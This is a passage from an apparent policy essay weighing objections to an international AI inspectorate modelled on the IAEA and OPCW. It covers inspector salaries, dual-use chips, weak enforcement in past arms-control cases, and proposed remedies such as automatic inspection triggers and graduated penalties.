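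Another objection is that an inspectorate could not hire the experts it needs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could pay more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with data centres that cost billions of dollars each. Borrowing experts from companies would be cheaper but would threaten the inspectorate's independence, as happened to UNSCOM when it relied on staff lent by governments. Brundage hopes AI systems could take over some of the auditing, but every party would have to trust those systems.

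Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because centrifuges and many of the chemicals the OPCW monitors also have civilian uses. The harder problem is judging whether a model's abilities are dangerous, because inspectors cannot determine that by measuring a quantity.

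The objection with the most evidence is that enforcement is weak. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president. An AI inspectorate could face similar trouble if it accused a powerful state or one of its allies.

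Wasil argues that inspectors who cannot punish anyone still give governments information they can use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated penalties, from stricter inspections to the loss of access to each other's markets. He also wants monitoring to continue during training, because inspectors who discover a prohibited model only after someone has copied it cannot give a warning in time.
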